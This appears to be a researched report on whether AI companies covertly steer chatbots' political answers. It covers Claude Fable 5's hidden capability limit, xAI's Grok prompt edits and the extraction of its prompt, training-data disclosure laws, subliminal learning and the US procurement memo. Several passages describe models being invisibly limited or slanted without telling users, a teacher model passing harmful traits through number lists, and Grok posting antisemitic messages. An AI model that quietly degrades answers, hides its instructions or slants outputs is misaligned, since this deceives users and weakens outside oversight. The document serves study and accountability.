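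The passage does not specify which of the three methods were active. Anthropic confirms in a revised version of the card that the original safeguard "involved runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". Early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and what Anthropic calls apparent distress in the model. The released version did not increase those signs of distress. A company can evidently test an intervention privately and remove some of its side effects before outsiders see any of the model's answers.

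Anthropic had different reasons for limiting the model than for hiding the limit. It limited the model because it worried about helping other developers build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models, and the safeguard would enforce the ban against those most willing to break it. According to *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the company later added national security as a reason. For example, it did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to improve their chips.

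Anthropic explained the secrecy only after the backlash, in a statement on X reproduced by Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models. It said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic said it could aim an invisible one more narrowly and release it quickly, with few false alarms. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* describes how such probing works. Automated attacks reword a request many times and learn from each refusal, but they learn much less from a slightly worse answer. The author wonders, though, why Anthropic didn't use secrecy for cybersecurity, where misuse seems more dangerous, if it works so well.

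Researchers noticed the passage within hours of the launch. Willison, who credits Jonathon Ready with drawing attention to it, believed it was the first silent intervention of this kind that Anthropic had announced. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collects the reactions. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling". Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation called it "secret sabotage". The foundation is one of the groups helping Anthropic review how Claude handles political conversations. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else.

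The blog post makes a more practical criticism. Users had helped Anthropic correct its earlier, visible safeguards by reporting harmless requests that triggered them, but they could not report mistakes by a safeguard they couldn't see. Anthropic could also widen the hidden safeguard's scope without anyone noticing, and AI safety researchers could not tell whether it covered their own projects. Zvi Mowshowitz is less critical in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He considers the limit itself legitimate and the secrecy a serious mistake that Anthropic fixed within 48 hours.

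Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and kept the restriction but made it visible. Requests about frontier development now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and programmers who use the model through their own software get a reason for any refusal. The company warned that the new version might catch more harmless requests. One reader of the blog post reported being switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a machine learning paper, and said the work was so good that they would not have known without the notice.

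On June 11 Anthropic also rewrote Section 1.5. The card's changelog records the revision, but readers now have to find an old copy to see the original description. This has probably added to some confusion in the press. Fable answered the affected requests itself, with reduced abilities, but Quiroz-Gutierrez, for example, reported that it had silently defaulted to a less capable model. Anthropic switched to another model only for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, and users could see the switch.

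The safeguard targeted engineering work, and nothing suggests that it affected answers about politics. It matters for claims of neutrality because the same methods could be applied to other topics. To slant answers about wealth taxes, for example, a company would need a classifier that recognised questions about taxes and a different steering direction. Camargo had shown only that companies could steer answers at runtime, whereas Anthropic has confirmed that it modified a commercial model that way, invisibly and for selected requests. Critics learned of the Fable safeguard from Anthropic's document rather than from Fable's answers, although they had only about two days to find it by testing.

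### Grok's instructions in 2025

The best-documented political cases all involve Grok, and all came to light in 2025. In February, just after xAI released Grok 3, an X user known as Wyatt Walls posted screenshots of the model's system prompt. According to VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources*, the prompt included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation".

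This instruction affected how Grok used its search results. A user asking who spreads misinformation would have received an ordinary-looking answer, with no sign that the model had set some sources aside. xAI had told nobody about the change. Users found it because the company deliberately let Grok reveal its prompt, which many companies try to prevent.

Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the instruction and blamed an employee who had added it without asking anyone. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, quotes him as saying that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". According to Babuschkin, Musk was not involved, and xAI removed the instruction as soon as users pointed it out. Babuschkin also argued that the episode showed the system "working as it should". He is partly right,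 since openness did expose the instruction, but only because someone happened to look and the slant was written down in the prompt.

The next change came to light on May 14, when Grok began to bring up the false claim of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about other subjects. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes the shift as "impossible to ignore". xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt of the Grok account on X, which "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", according to a statement quoted by IT-Online. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever made the change had got around the company's review process.

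xAI did not name the person or explain exactly how they had changed the model. Grok offered its own explanation, which *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* quotes. It said that its prompt told it to "accept the narrative of 'white genocide' in South Africa as real", even when the question was about something else. The explanation fits Grok's behaviour, but a model that had just been discussing the subject could also have invented it.

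The company promised to set up a team to monitor Grok around the clock, tighten its checks on changes to the prompt, and publish its system prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Publishing them would let anyone compare each new version with the last.

### What the published prompts revealed and missed

The published prompts proved useful within two months. In early July 2025, xAI told Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported the change and the complaints about it on July 8. On July 11, xAI added an instruction to "not blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media". Four days later, it restored an earlier prompt that permitted "politically incorrect" answers.

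The New York Times studied how these edits affected Grok's politics. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, the answers moved to the right. On July 8 Grok answered that the number of genders was "potentially infinite", but by July 11 it answered that there were only two and described the earlier idea as "subjective fluff". A version for businesses, which runs without these editorial instructions, gave much more neutral answers to the same questions.

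That comparison weakens Brookings' view that fine-tuning most likely moved Grok to the right that month. In the Times' results, Grok's answers changed within days of the prompt edits and were more neutral without them, so the prompt is at least as plausible an explanation. Outsiders could argue this only because they had the dated prompts and a version of Grok that did not use them.

But the published record turned out to be incomplete. On July 8 Grok posted antisemitic messages, and Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that it also adopted a new name. xAI traced the behaviour to a code update late on July 7 that had restored old instructions. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that these instructions were live for 16 hours before xAI took the chatbot offline to fix the problem.

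To find the cause, xAI's engineers ran ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system at a time and check what changes. They identified three instructions, which Willison (2025) reproduces. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to match the tone of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, the three together led Grok to echo hateful posts in the same thread. Only one of them mentions politics, so someone reading them beforehand might not have predicted the result.

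Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, then compared xAI's explanation with its public record. The instruction about offending people did not appear anywhere in the history of the published prompts. Grok had been running on text that the public could not see, two months after xAI had promised to publish its prompts. Willison did not accuse xAI of hiding the instruction. The company updated the public collection by hand, and Willison recommended an automatic process that would publish each prompt as it went live. (Proving that a published prompt is the one in use is a separate technical problem.)

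A political habit can arise without any instruction. Also in July, users noticed that the new Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions before answering contested questions, though not before answering questions such as which mango is best. Its published prompt did not tell it to do this, so an examiner who had checked the prompt beforehand for bias towards Musk would have found none. For contentious topics, the prompt called for sources "representing all parties and stakeholders", according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*. Willison thought the model gave Musk's views weight because it had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI. xAI responded by adding an instruction to give "your own reasoned perspective", and Willison could point to the edit in the public collection.

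*How to stop AI chatbots going rogue* (2025), by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, welcomes the published prompts but argues that xAI's focus on prompts rather than training data will change Grok's style more than its substance. The Times' results suggest that prompts can change substance too, since one set of edits reversed an answer on a contested issue. Full Fact is right, though, that a published prompt doesn't show what the model learned in training.

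Most companies don't publish even that much. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (November 2025) compares eight developers, of which only Anthropic and xAI published the system prompts of their leading models. The others were OpenAI, Google, Meta and three Chinese companies. Anthropic has published prompts for its own apps since August 2024, but they have left out the descriptions of the tools the model can use, and they don't apply to products that other businesses build on Claude.

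xAI blamed individual employees for the changes in February and May and a coding error for the one on July 7. Outsiders could not check any of these explanations. Even if all of them are true, they undermine a claim of neutrality in a different way, because they mean that one person could twice change how a widely used chatbot handled a political subject without approval. A company may sincerely intend its chatbot to be neutral and still serve slanted answers until somebody notices.

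### Google's images and WhatsApp's instructions

An earlier intervention also came to light through conspicuous outputs. In February 2024, users of Google's Gemini asked for pictures of German soldiers from the Second World War and of America's founding fathers, and some of the pictures showed people of colour. Google suspended the generation of images of people. It said it had tuned the system to show a range of people and had failed to allow for requests where a range was plainly wrong. Google had not told users about this adjustment. Many conservatives saw the pictures as proof of a political agenda, while Google described a reasonable aim that it had carried out badly, and the pictures were consistent with both explanations.

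*WhatsApp's Hidden AI Instructions Told Chatbot Not to Mention Privacy Complaints* (Ofonagoro, October 2026) reported another undisclosed instruction. Like Grok's instruction of February 2025, it told a chatbot to leave something out, though it was not partisan. Users find omissions harder to notice than additions. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, was one of the companies that did not publish system prompts at the time of the Future of Life Institute's comparison.

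### What a quieter change would look like

Outsiders discovered the Grok and Gemini cases because they could extract a prompt or because the outputs were bizarre. They learned about the Fable 5 safeguard because Anthropic disclosed it. A more careful company could have avoided discovery in each case.

| Case | How outsiders found out | A version they might have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, February 2024 | The pictures contradicted well-known history | The same adjustment, applied only to scenes with no correct answer |
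| Grok, February 2025 | Users got the chatbot to show its prompt | A search system that drops the same sources before the model sees them |
| Grok, May 2025 | Grok raised the subject in unrelated conversations | The same claim, made only in answers about South Africa |
| Grok, July 7–8, 2025 | Grok posted openly antisemitic messages | An instruction that changes emphasis but not tone |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Anthropic described the safeguard in its system card | The same safeguard, with no description |

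Altering a model's word probabilities would leave no text to extract or strange answer to screenshot, so outsiders would depend on disclosure by the company, a leak by an employee, or a test designed to detect the change.

A hidden lean can have a large effect even if nobody reports it. Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, describes an Anthropic study in which experts worked with an AI agent that had a hidden lean. Their decisions followed the lean 86% of the time, versus 50% by chance. The task was fairly value-neutral and the stakes were low. Lasser suspects that people are harder to influence when a task matters to them or when the lean conflicts with their own biases, so the effect on political opinions could be much smaller.

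It would be a mistake to conclude from all this that companies are secretly steering political answers. Subtle steering would be hard to find, but so would steering that does not exist. A short calculation shows how much a failure to find anything should change someone's mind. Let p be the probability they gave to hidden steering at the start, and d the chance that outsiders would have discovered it by now if it existed. If outsiders have found nothing, the new probability is:

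p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Someone might start out thinking there is a 20% chance that a company is secretly steering its model's answers. If outsiders would discover such steering 80% of the time, finding nothing lowers that estimate to about 5%. If they would discover it only 10% of the time, the estimate falls to about 18%. Finding nothing never raises the estimate, so people who suspect a company need some positive evidence, such as an extracted instruction or a sudden change in answers that has no other explanation.

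Apparent evidence of concealment can also have an innocent cause. In July 2025 a user reported that xAI's Grok 4 Heavy refused to show its system prompt, which looked like a retreat from the company's policy of openness. Willison passed on the report but later added that the interface might have failed to display the text.

Companies also have reasons to avoid secret political steering. Engineers would have to build and maintain it, any of them could expose it, and customers react angrily to a hidden change even when the company discloses it on the first day, as they did with Fable 5. A measured slant is also not good evidence that somebody intended it. Musk openly wanted Grok to move to the right, and xAI's July 2025 prompt edits moved it that way, but Americans in Hall's later survey still rated Grok the most left-leaning model.

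## What do companies disclose about training, and can it be checked?

To learn what went into a model's training, outsiders depend mostly on the company's own description, which is usually short.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 describes the model's data sources in one sentence, which Hickok (2026) quotes in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*. The sentence begins with "diverse datasets, including information that is publicly available on the internet" and names the same few groups of sources as the later card for GPT-5.6. Hickok objects that such a description doesn't show whether a model learned from reliable sources or polarised ones. US agencies that buy models don't have to ask for more detail.

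To check for a political slant, an outsider would need several details that OpenAI leaves out:

| Missing detail | How it could affect the model's politics |
|---|---|
| The names of the sources, and each one's share of the text | A model that reads twice as much of one side's journalism may adopt its assumptions |
| The filtering rules | A filter for "harmful content" may remove more of one side's writing |
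| Who rated the answers | Raters of similar age, education or nationality may share a lean |
| The raters' instructions | A preference for "compassionate" answers may favour one side on welfare or crime |
| Which models wrote any artificial training text | A model can pass on its own leanings |

### How little most companies publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 AI companies on how much they disclose. Researchers from Stanford and several other universities wrote 100 yes-or-no criteria about how a company builds a model, what the model can do and how people use it. They contacted 23 companies, and seven filled in a report on their main model. For six others, including Anthropic and xAI, the team compiled the report from public documents with an AI agent's help. Two researchers scored each criterion separately and agreed 89.4% of the time.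 Companies could then contest their scores or publish more information, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

The final average was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Training data was one of the weakest areas:

| Company | Criteria met on how it acquired the data (of 12) | Criteria met on what the data contains (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
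| IBM | 12 | 5 |
| AI21 Labs | 11 | 0 |
| Writer | 7 | 2 |
| Google | 4 | 0 |
| Meta | 4 | 1 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 0 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 |

Eight of the 13 companies met none of the criteria for disclosing what their training data contains, such as its size, languages and subject areas. Only IBM named the sources it had licensed, although the press has widely reported licensing deals at other companies.

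IBM's result shows that a company can publish these details and stay in business. But IBM sells mainly to other businesses and estimates that the model cost about $10 million to build, so it probably has less to lose to imitators than OpenAI does.

The average was 58 in 2024, and Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency has declined. The drop in the average is hard to interpret because they kept only nine of the old criteria unchanged, replaced more than half and made others stricter. Better evidence of a decline is that the number of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 14 to seven, and that some companies stopped publishing information they had published before.

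None of the criteria on training data concerns politics. The closest ones cover the instructions companies give to people who write training text and the mix of subjects in the data. A company could therefore get full marks without revealing whether its data leans left or right. The researchers awarded points for publishing information and did not inspect the data behind it.

### What Europe and California require

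Two laws now require companies to publish a summary of their training data. The European Union's AI Act applies to general-purpose models, and the European Commission issued a template for the summary in July 2025. The other law is California's AB 2013. The newsletter article *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) sets out the law's twelve topics.

| | EU template | California's AB 2013 |
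|---|---|---|
| Start of the duty | August 2025 for new models, August 2027 for older ones | January 2026, for releases since January 2022 |
| Sources | Large public datasets by name, the company's web crawlers, and the top 10% of websites by amount of text collected | The sources or owners of the datasets, at a high level |
| Amounts | Broad ranges, such as more than 10 trillion tokens | The number of data points, as a range or estimate |
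| Text written by models | Whether the company used it, and which models wrote it | Whether the company used it |
| Filtering | Steps to respect copyright and remove illegal content | Whether and why the company cleaned or processed the data |
| Political balance | Nothing | Nothing |

The European list of websites is the most useful item for someone who suspects a political slant. Ceron and colleagues used web addresses to count articles from news outlets with a known political lean in three pre-training datasets, and found more from left-leaning outlets. An outsider could do the same with a company's list, but only roughly, because the template does not require companies to give each site's share of the text. Neither law requires companies to publish the instructions they gave to raters.

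Signing the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models does not seem to have made companies much more open about their data. Signatories scored slightly higher in the Transparency Index, but Wan and colleagues trace most of the difference to other subjects, such as usage policies. They gathered most of their evidence before the European duty began, so the index can't be used to judge how well the template works.

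In California, both OpenAI and xAI have published summaries. OpenAI's covers all its systems together and groups the data into public material, data from partnerships, information from users and human trainers, and artificial data. It adds that collection began around 2018. A reader learns little more about politics from this than from the system card. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* lists Anthropic as another company working to comply. (CAIDP, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, is Hickok's organisation and supports the law.)

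xAI published its summary while asking the courts to block the law. It sued in December 2025, and Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its description of the law as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". xAI argues that the state is forcing it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, that the law is too vague, and that making it reveal trade secrets amounts to taking its property. In its view, even a partial list of sources could show rivals what to collect.

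California answers that the summaries are factual product information, like other disclosures companies make to customers, and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. The state also argues that the summaries help people work out where a system's biases might come from. That is a good argument for detailed summaries, but OpenAI's summary is too general to help anyone do this. California defends the law by saying it requires only high-level descriptions, which weakens the state's claim that the summaries are useful.

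In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator*, a law firm's commentary, stresses that the judge decided only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard xAI's appeal on November 18. One of the judges asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand such information would end. The court had not ruled by November 28, so companies still have to publish the summaries.

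### Who checks the summaries

Neither law requires an independent examiner to compare a summary with the data. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to fine companies since August 2026, but under the Act's preamble its role is to monitor whether companies have met the duty, without assessing the training data work by work for copyright. AB 2013 sets no penalties of its own and would most likely be enforced through California's general law against unfair business practices. Popular AI reports that the state's Justice Department has requested money to monitor compliance. Officials can easily see when a summary is missing, but they would need access to the data or a whistleblower to find out that a published summary is false.

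Lawsuits offer a stronger check because each side must give the other relevant evidence, in a stage called discovery. Copyright cases have already forced AI companies to answer detailed questions about their data, though the answers are not always convincing. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports on a September 2026 hearing, after Meta had identified only nine magazine issues, spread over 17 years, as training material. The judge told Meta's lawyer that so low a number "seems rather fanciful to me". The remark shows why a judge might not want to rely on a company's search of its own files, though it does not prove that Meta left anything out.

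OpenAI's dispute with The New York Times and other publishers raised a similar question. The publishers wanted a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed. OpenAI offered to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. It argued that almost all the others had nothing to do with the case and that its users expected privacy. The publishers replied that they needed the whole sample to test OpenAI's defence. In January 2026 a federal judge in New York, Sidney Stein, upheld an order requiring OpenAI to hand over all 20 million.

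The ChatGPT conversations disclosed to publishers in discovery could help check a claim of neutrality, although they are not training data. OpenAI estimates that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show bias, but does not say what share of all responses are political. A researcher could calculate that share from such a sample. The publishers' lawyers cannot simply publish it, because courts usually restrict how each side may use confidential evidence. Discovery also serves the legal claim, so a publisher looks for its own articles and has no reason to count how many of the other documents favour higher taxes.

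### Guessing the training data from the answers

Researchers have tried to work out what a model trained on without the company's help. The usual method, called membership inference, relies on the fact that a model tends to find text it has seen before more predictable. The tester feeds in a document of n tokens and calculates:

loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln P(each token, given the tokens before it)

A low loss means that the model predicted the document well, so the tester guesses that it was in the training data.

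Attempts to infer whether a model was trained on a particular document, known as membership inference attacks, are rarely much more accurate than chance. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tested several of these attacks on the Pythia models, whose training data is public, so every guess could be checked, and found that most barely beat chance. Large models are trained on enormous amounts of text, most of it only about once, so a single document leaves little trace. Many documents outside the training data also share phrases with documents inside it, and an ordinary news story may be predictable whether or not the model was trained on it.

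A method that identifies training articles only slightly better than chance can miss even a large imbalance. Suppose a tester has 1,000 left-leaning articles and 1,000 right-leaning ones, and the company trained on 600 of the first group and 300 of the second. If the method flags 55% of the articles the company used and 45% of those it did not, it will flag about 510 left-leaning articles and 480 right-leaning ones, even though the company used twice as many left-leaning articles.

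| | Used in training | Flagged by the method |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning articles | 600 | 330 + 180 = 510 |
| Right-leaning articles | 300 | 165 + 315 = 480 |

The real ratio is 2 to 1, but the tester sees 510 against 480, a gap that chance could easily produce. The formula also requires the model's probabilities, so testers cannot apply it to commercial services that return only text.

If a model reproduces a long passage word for word, that is stronger evidence, because it has almost certainly been exposed to the text somewhere. But a model that fails to reproduce a passage may still have trained on it. Neither method reveals anything about the people who rated the answers.

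### What researchers learn when the data is open

Researchers can already study a few models whose developers have published everything, but most models called "open" do not meet that standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable releases and found that, although users can download the weights, none came with the full description of the data that the standard definition of open-source AI calls for. By contrast, a public consortium in Switzerland has released its model's weights, data and training code.

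A researcher with access to the training data can measure its political content from a small sample. Ceron and colleagues used almost 474,000 documents from Olmo 3's main pre-training dataset, but a random sample of 10,000 would have been enough to find the dataset's leftward skew. Such a sample would contain about 384 left-leaning documents and 217 right-leaning ones, and the 95% range for the ratio of left to right would be about 1.5 to 2.1. A company could therefore let an outsider measure the skew without publishing the whole dataset.

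The measurement depends on the language models that label the documents. When Ceron and colleagues tested their labelling system on news articles that people had rated, it labelled 14% of the neutral ones left or right. If it mislabelled 1% of the neutral documents in Olmo 3's data in the same way, those errors would make up about a sixth of the documents it called political. The system also missed more left-leaning articles than right-leaning ones, so the true skew could be larger.

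The researchers then compared the political stances in the data with the models' own. They took 239 statements from European voting quizzes, such as one on free childcare, and collected 2,160 answers to each from every model, using 72 combinations of wording and instructions. Olmo 3 had the same policy leaning after pre-training as in its finished version. The correlation between its stances and those in its data rose only slightly, from 0.91 after pre-training to 0.96 after the first stage of post-training. This suggests its political leaning was largely in place before anyone rated an answer.

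The evidence that each model got its lean from its own data is weaker. The stances in the four pre-training datasets were almost identical (r = 0.96), so each model's opinions would match another model's data nearly as well as its own. The correlation for Pythia was also lower, at 0.66, and not statistically significant. The results are consistent with English web text generally leaning this way and models learning that lean from it, but only retraining a model on different data could confirm this.

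### A bias that appeared after pre-training

*It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about a different kind of bias, the tendency to favour particular countries. The study used seven families of small models from American, French and Chinese companies that had released both the base version and the finished chat version, so it did not need anyone's training data.

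They wrote 79 short scenarios about disputes between two countries. In one, a military aircraft from country A enters country B's airspace, and B shoots it down. The researchers filled in real countries and asked each model which had acted more justifiably, and separately which had acted less justifiably. They swapped the order of the countries and kept only the 31 scenarios in which most models' answers flipped with the question, as a real preference should. They then measured how strongly each model favoured China:

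score = ln P(China) − ln P(other country)

A score of 0 is neutral, +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour, and +3 means about 20 to 1. These are the English results for the four Chinese families:

| Model | Company | Base version | Chat version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | Alibaba | −0.15 | +2.91 |
| GLM 4 | Zhipu | −1.47 | −0.10 |
| Baichuan 2 | Baichuan | −0.25 | +0.17 |
| Yi 1.5 | 01.AI | −0.47 | −0.72 |

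Qwen's base version was close to neutral, but its chat version favoured China by about 18 to 1. The three Western families all moved against China. In six of the seven families, post-training moved the model in the direction one might expect given its maker's home country. Seven families are too few to be sure of the pattern. If each direction were a coin toss, a split at least as lopsided as six to one would happen 12.5% of the time. A second test, which also takes into account the size of each shift, gave a probability of 3.2%.

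Qwen's preference weakened but did not disappear when the researchers told it to answer "as neutrally as possible regardless of countries involved". Its score on the "more justifiably" question fell from 3.09 to 1.37, which still means odds of about 4 to 1. The preference extended to invented countries, with Qwen rating the Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" highest and the English-sounding "Bretherland" lowest.

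The paper's evidence does not fully support its title. Post-training also uses data, and the companies did not release enough detail to separate the effects of human ratings from those of example conversations or safety training. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that the bias might be a side effect of training for something else, such as helpfulness. A base model may also have a preference that a multiple-choice question does not reveal. Mistral's base version almost never answered A or B, so its score means little. GLM's base version behaved so differently from the others that the researchers suspect it had already received some post-training.

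The two studies are compatible, because a model could pick up a lean on welfare from web text and a lean on China from later training. But a company that published only its pre-training data could leave out the source of a bias like Qwen's. If it also released the base version, outsiders could compare the model before and after the later training without seeing any of the data.

### Finding the stage but not the cause

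In a third study, *From Leniency to Suspicion*, AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) tested whether models rate a claim as true less often when the person posting it has a lower-status job. They attached invented profiles to statements that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had already rated, then asked the model whether each statement was true. In one set of profiles, only the job changed, for example from accountant to line cook.

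Two post-training recipes have been applied to the same base model, Llama 3.1 70B, so their effects can be compared. Meta's own recipe hardly changed how much the poster's job affected whether the model called a claim false. An open recipe called Tülu 3 made the model more likely to call a claim false when the poster had a lower-status job. Because the base model was the same, the recipe must have made the difference. OLMo 2 32B, which was trained with much of the same data as Tülu 3, changed in the same way. The effect was less than one percentage point, but it held up on new claims.

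For OLMo 2, the researchers also had copies of the model saved between stages of training. The base version's outputs showed slightly more trust in people with lower-status jobs. This pattern reversed during supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example conversations.

They then searched all 866,138 of those conversations for the cause but did not find it. Lower-status jobs appeared in only 0.43% of users' messages, and no single source paired them with doubtful replies. AlDahoul and Zaki think the cause is probably spread thinly across the data. To find it, someone would have to retrain the model with and without the suspect parts. Retraining is expensive even for researchers who have the full training recipe, and outsiders studying ChatGPT cannot do it at all.

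The study also includes a smaller test of party labels on 552 politically neutral claims. After post-training, both Llama-based models became more doubtful of self-described Republicans relative to Democrats, by at most roughly 1 to 2.5 percentage points, while OLMo 2 moved slightly the other way. The party effect therefore seemed to depend on the base model, whereas the job effect depended on the training recipe. The researchers treat this result as secondary, but it suggests that two biases in one model can have different origins.

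Training also changed how some models responded to meaningless details. For example, a favourite-colour emoji in the profile could shift the answers as much as a job did. A small political shift after training is therefore weak evidence of political bias until an auditor has compared it with the shifts caused by such details. None of the seven commercial models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, expressed more doubt about people with lower-status jobs, so a bias in an open model may not exist in a closed one.

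### When the data looks harmless

Searching the data can also fail because a model can pick up a trait from text that has no visible connection to it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) call this *Subliminal Learning*. They told a model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any reply that contained anything but numbers, then trained a second copy of the original model on the lists. Asked for its favourite animal, the second copy chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before this training.

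The same thing happened with a more serious trait. When the teacher model had learned to give harmful advice, students trained on its numbers sometimes gave harmful answers too, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

A short piece of mathematics explains why this is possible. Suppose that teacher and student start with identical weights, and that training has changed the teacher's weights by a small amount t. Let J describe how the model's outputs on some text respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jt. One small step of training the student to copy them changes its weights by:

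s = ηJᵀJt

Here η is the size of the step. The overlap between the two changes is:

t · s = η‖Jt‖² ≥ 0

Because a square cannot be negative, training a student model to copy a teacher model never moves the student further from the teacher, whatever the text is about. Usually it moves the student closer, and the student also picks up some of the teacher's other traits.

The argument depends on the two models starting from the same or very similar weights, and in the experiments the effect mostly disappeared when they did not. The risk would therefore be greatest when a company trains a new model on text from another version of the same model. Cloud and colleagues did not test whether political opinions spread this way, but if they do, a model with a political lean could pass it on through mathematics exercises or code, and an examiner who read every line would find nothing political.

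Companies that fill in the European template have to name the model that generated their synthetic training data, while California's law only requires them to say whether they used any. The name is more useful to an examiner, who could then test that model for a political lean.

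## What proof of neutrality do governments ask for?

The public gets little evidence about a model's politics, but a large customer can demand more. The US government buys chatbots for its staff, and since 2025 it has required them to be politically neutral as a condition of sale. A separate federal proposal would use consumer protection law against companies that hide a political slant from any customer.

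### A rule about intent and disclosure

President Trump issued Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), on July 23, 2025. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality.

Truth-seeking means a model answers factual questions truthfully, prioritises historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledges uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Ideological neutrality means the model is a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in the model's answers unless the user prompted the judgments or can readily access them.

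Whether a developer has broken this rule depends on what it intended and what it disclosed. Suppose four chatbots give the same one-sided answer in favour of taxing the wealthy:

| Why the answer is one-sided | Does the rule for developers forbid it? |
|---|---|
| A hidden system prompt tells the model to favour higher taxes | Yes |
| The company uses the same prompt but shows it to users | No, because users can see the judgment |
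| The training text leaned that way and nobody at the company noticed | No, because nobody intended it |
| The user asked for the case for higher taxes | No, because the user prompted it |

Testing can't show which chatbot has the hidden prompt, because their answers are identical. An agency would need to see the prompt. If a slant came from training, the agency would need the raters' instructions and internal documents about why the company wrote those instructions.

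The order also does not settle whether a slant counts as intentional if a company never planned it but discovers it and decides not to fix it. It does not define "readily accessible" either, so it is unclear whether disclosure in a system card would be enough. Anthropic disclosed Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard only in its system card, where most users would never have looked.

### What agencies have to request

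The order left the details to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management. Its director, Russell Vought, issued them on December 11, 2025, three weeks after the order's deadline. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, a memo also known as M-26-04, lists four things that agencies must request when they buy a language model:

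| Required item | What it contains | What it could show about a slant |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | The uses that the developer allows and forbids | Very little |
| Model, system or data card | Usually a summary of training, known risks and test scores | Whatever the company chose to include |
| Resources for users | Tutorials and guides | Very little |
| A way to give feedback | An inbox or contact for reporting answers that break the principles | Complaints, but not their causes |

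Most large developers already produce these items. The cards are the most informative, but not all of them include a political score.

Agencies may request more if they think their planned use calls for it, for example when the public will use the model. The optional items include:

- system prompts, especially the parts about questions where the facts are incomplete or open to interpretation
- the kinds of answers that filters block
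- the results and methods of the vendor's bias tests, such as tests with paired political prompts
- any training that took place outside the United States, and where
- any changes made to comply with the rules of a government other than the US federal government
- any prompts, filters or fine-tuning that a reseller added to another company's model.

The required items might have revealed the Fable 5 safeguard, since they can include a system card. They would not have revealed the February 2025 instruction telling Grok to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump, because system prompts are optional. Neither list mentions steering vectors or altered word probabilities. An agency could still ask about these methods, since the optional list only gives examples, but its staff would have to know that they exist. The memo also doesn't call for the names of data sources, some of which European law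 requires companies to publish.

Vought advises agencies to avoid demanding "sensitive technical data", such as a model's weights, where possible. This protects trade secrets, but it also rules out most examinations of the model's internal activity.

Agencies should write the relevant requirements into their contracts as "material" to eligibility and payment, which makes it easier to end a contract if the vendor refuses to fix a violation. Under the executive order, the vendor then pays for removing the model. The memo does not cover national security systems, although Vought encourages agencies to apply it there where feasible. It expires on December 11, 2027, unless OMB extends it.

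### How the Energy Department applies the memo

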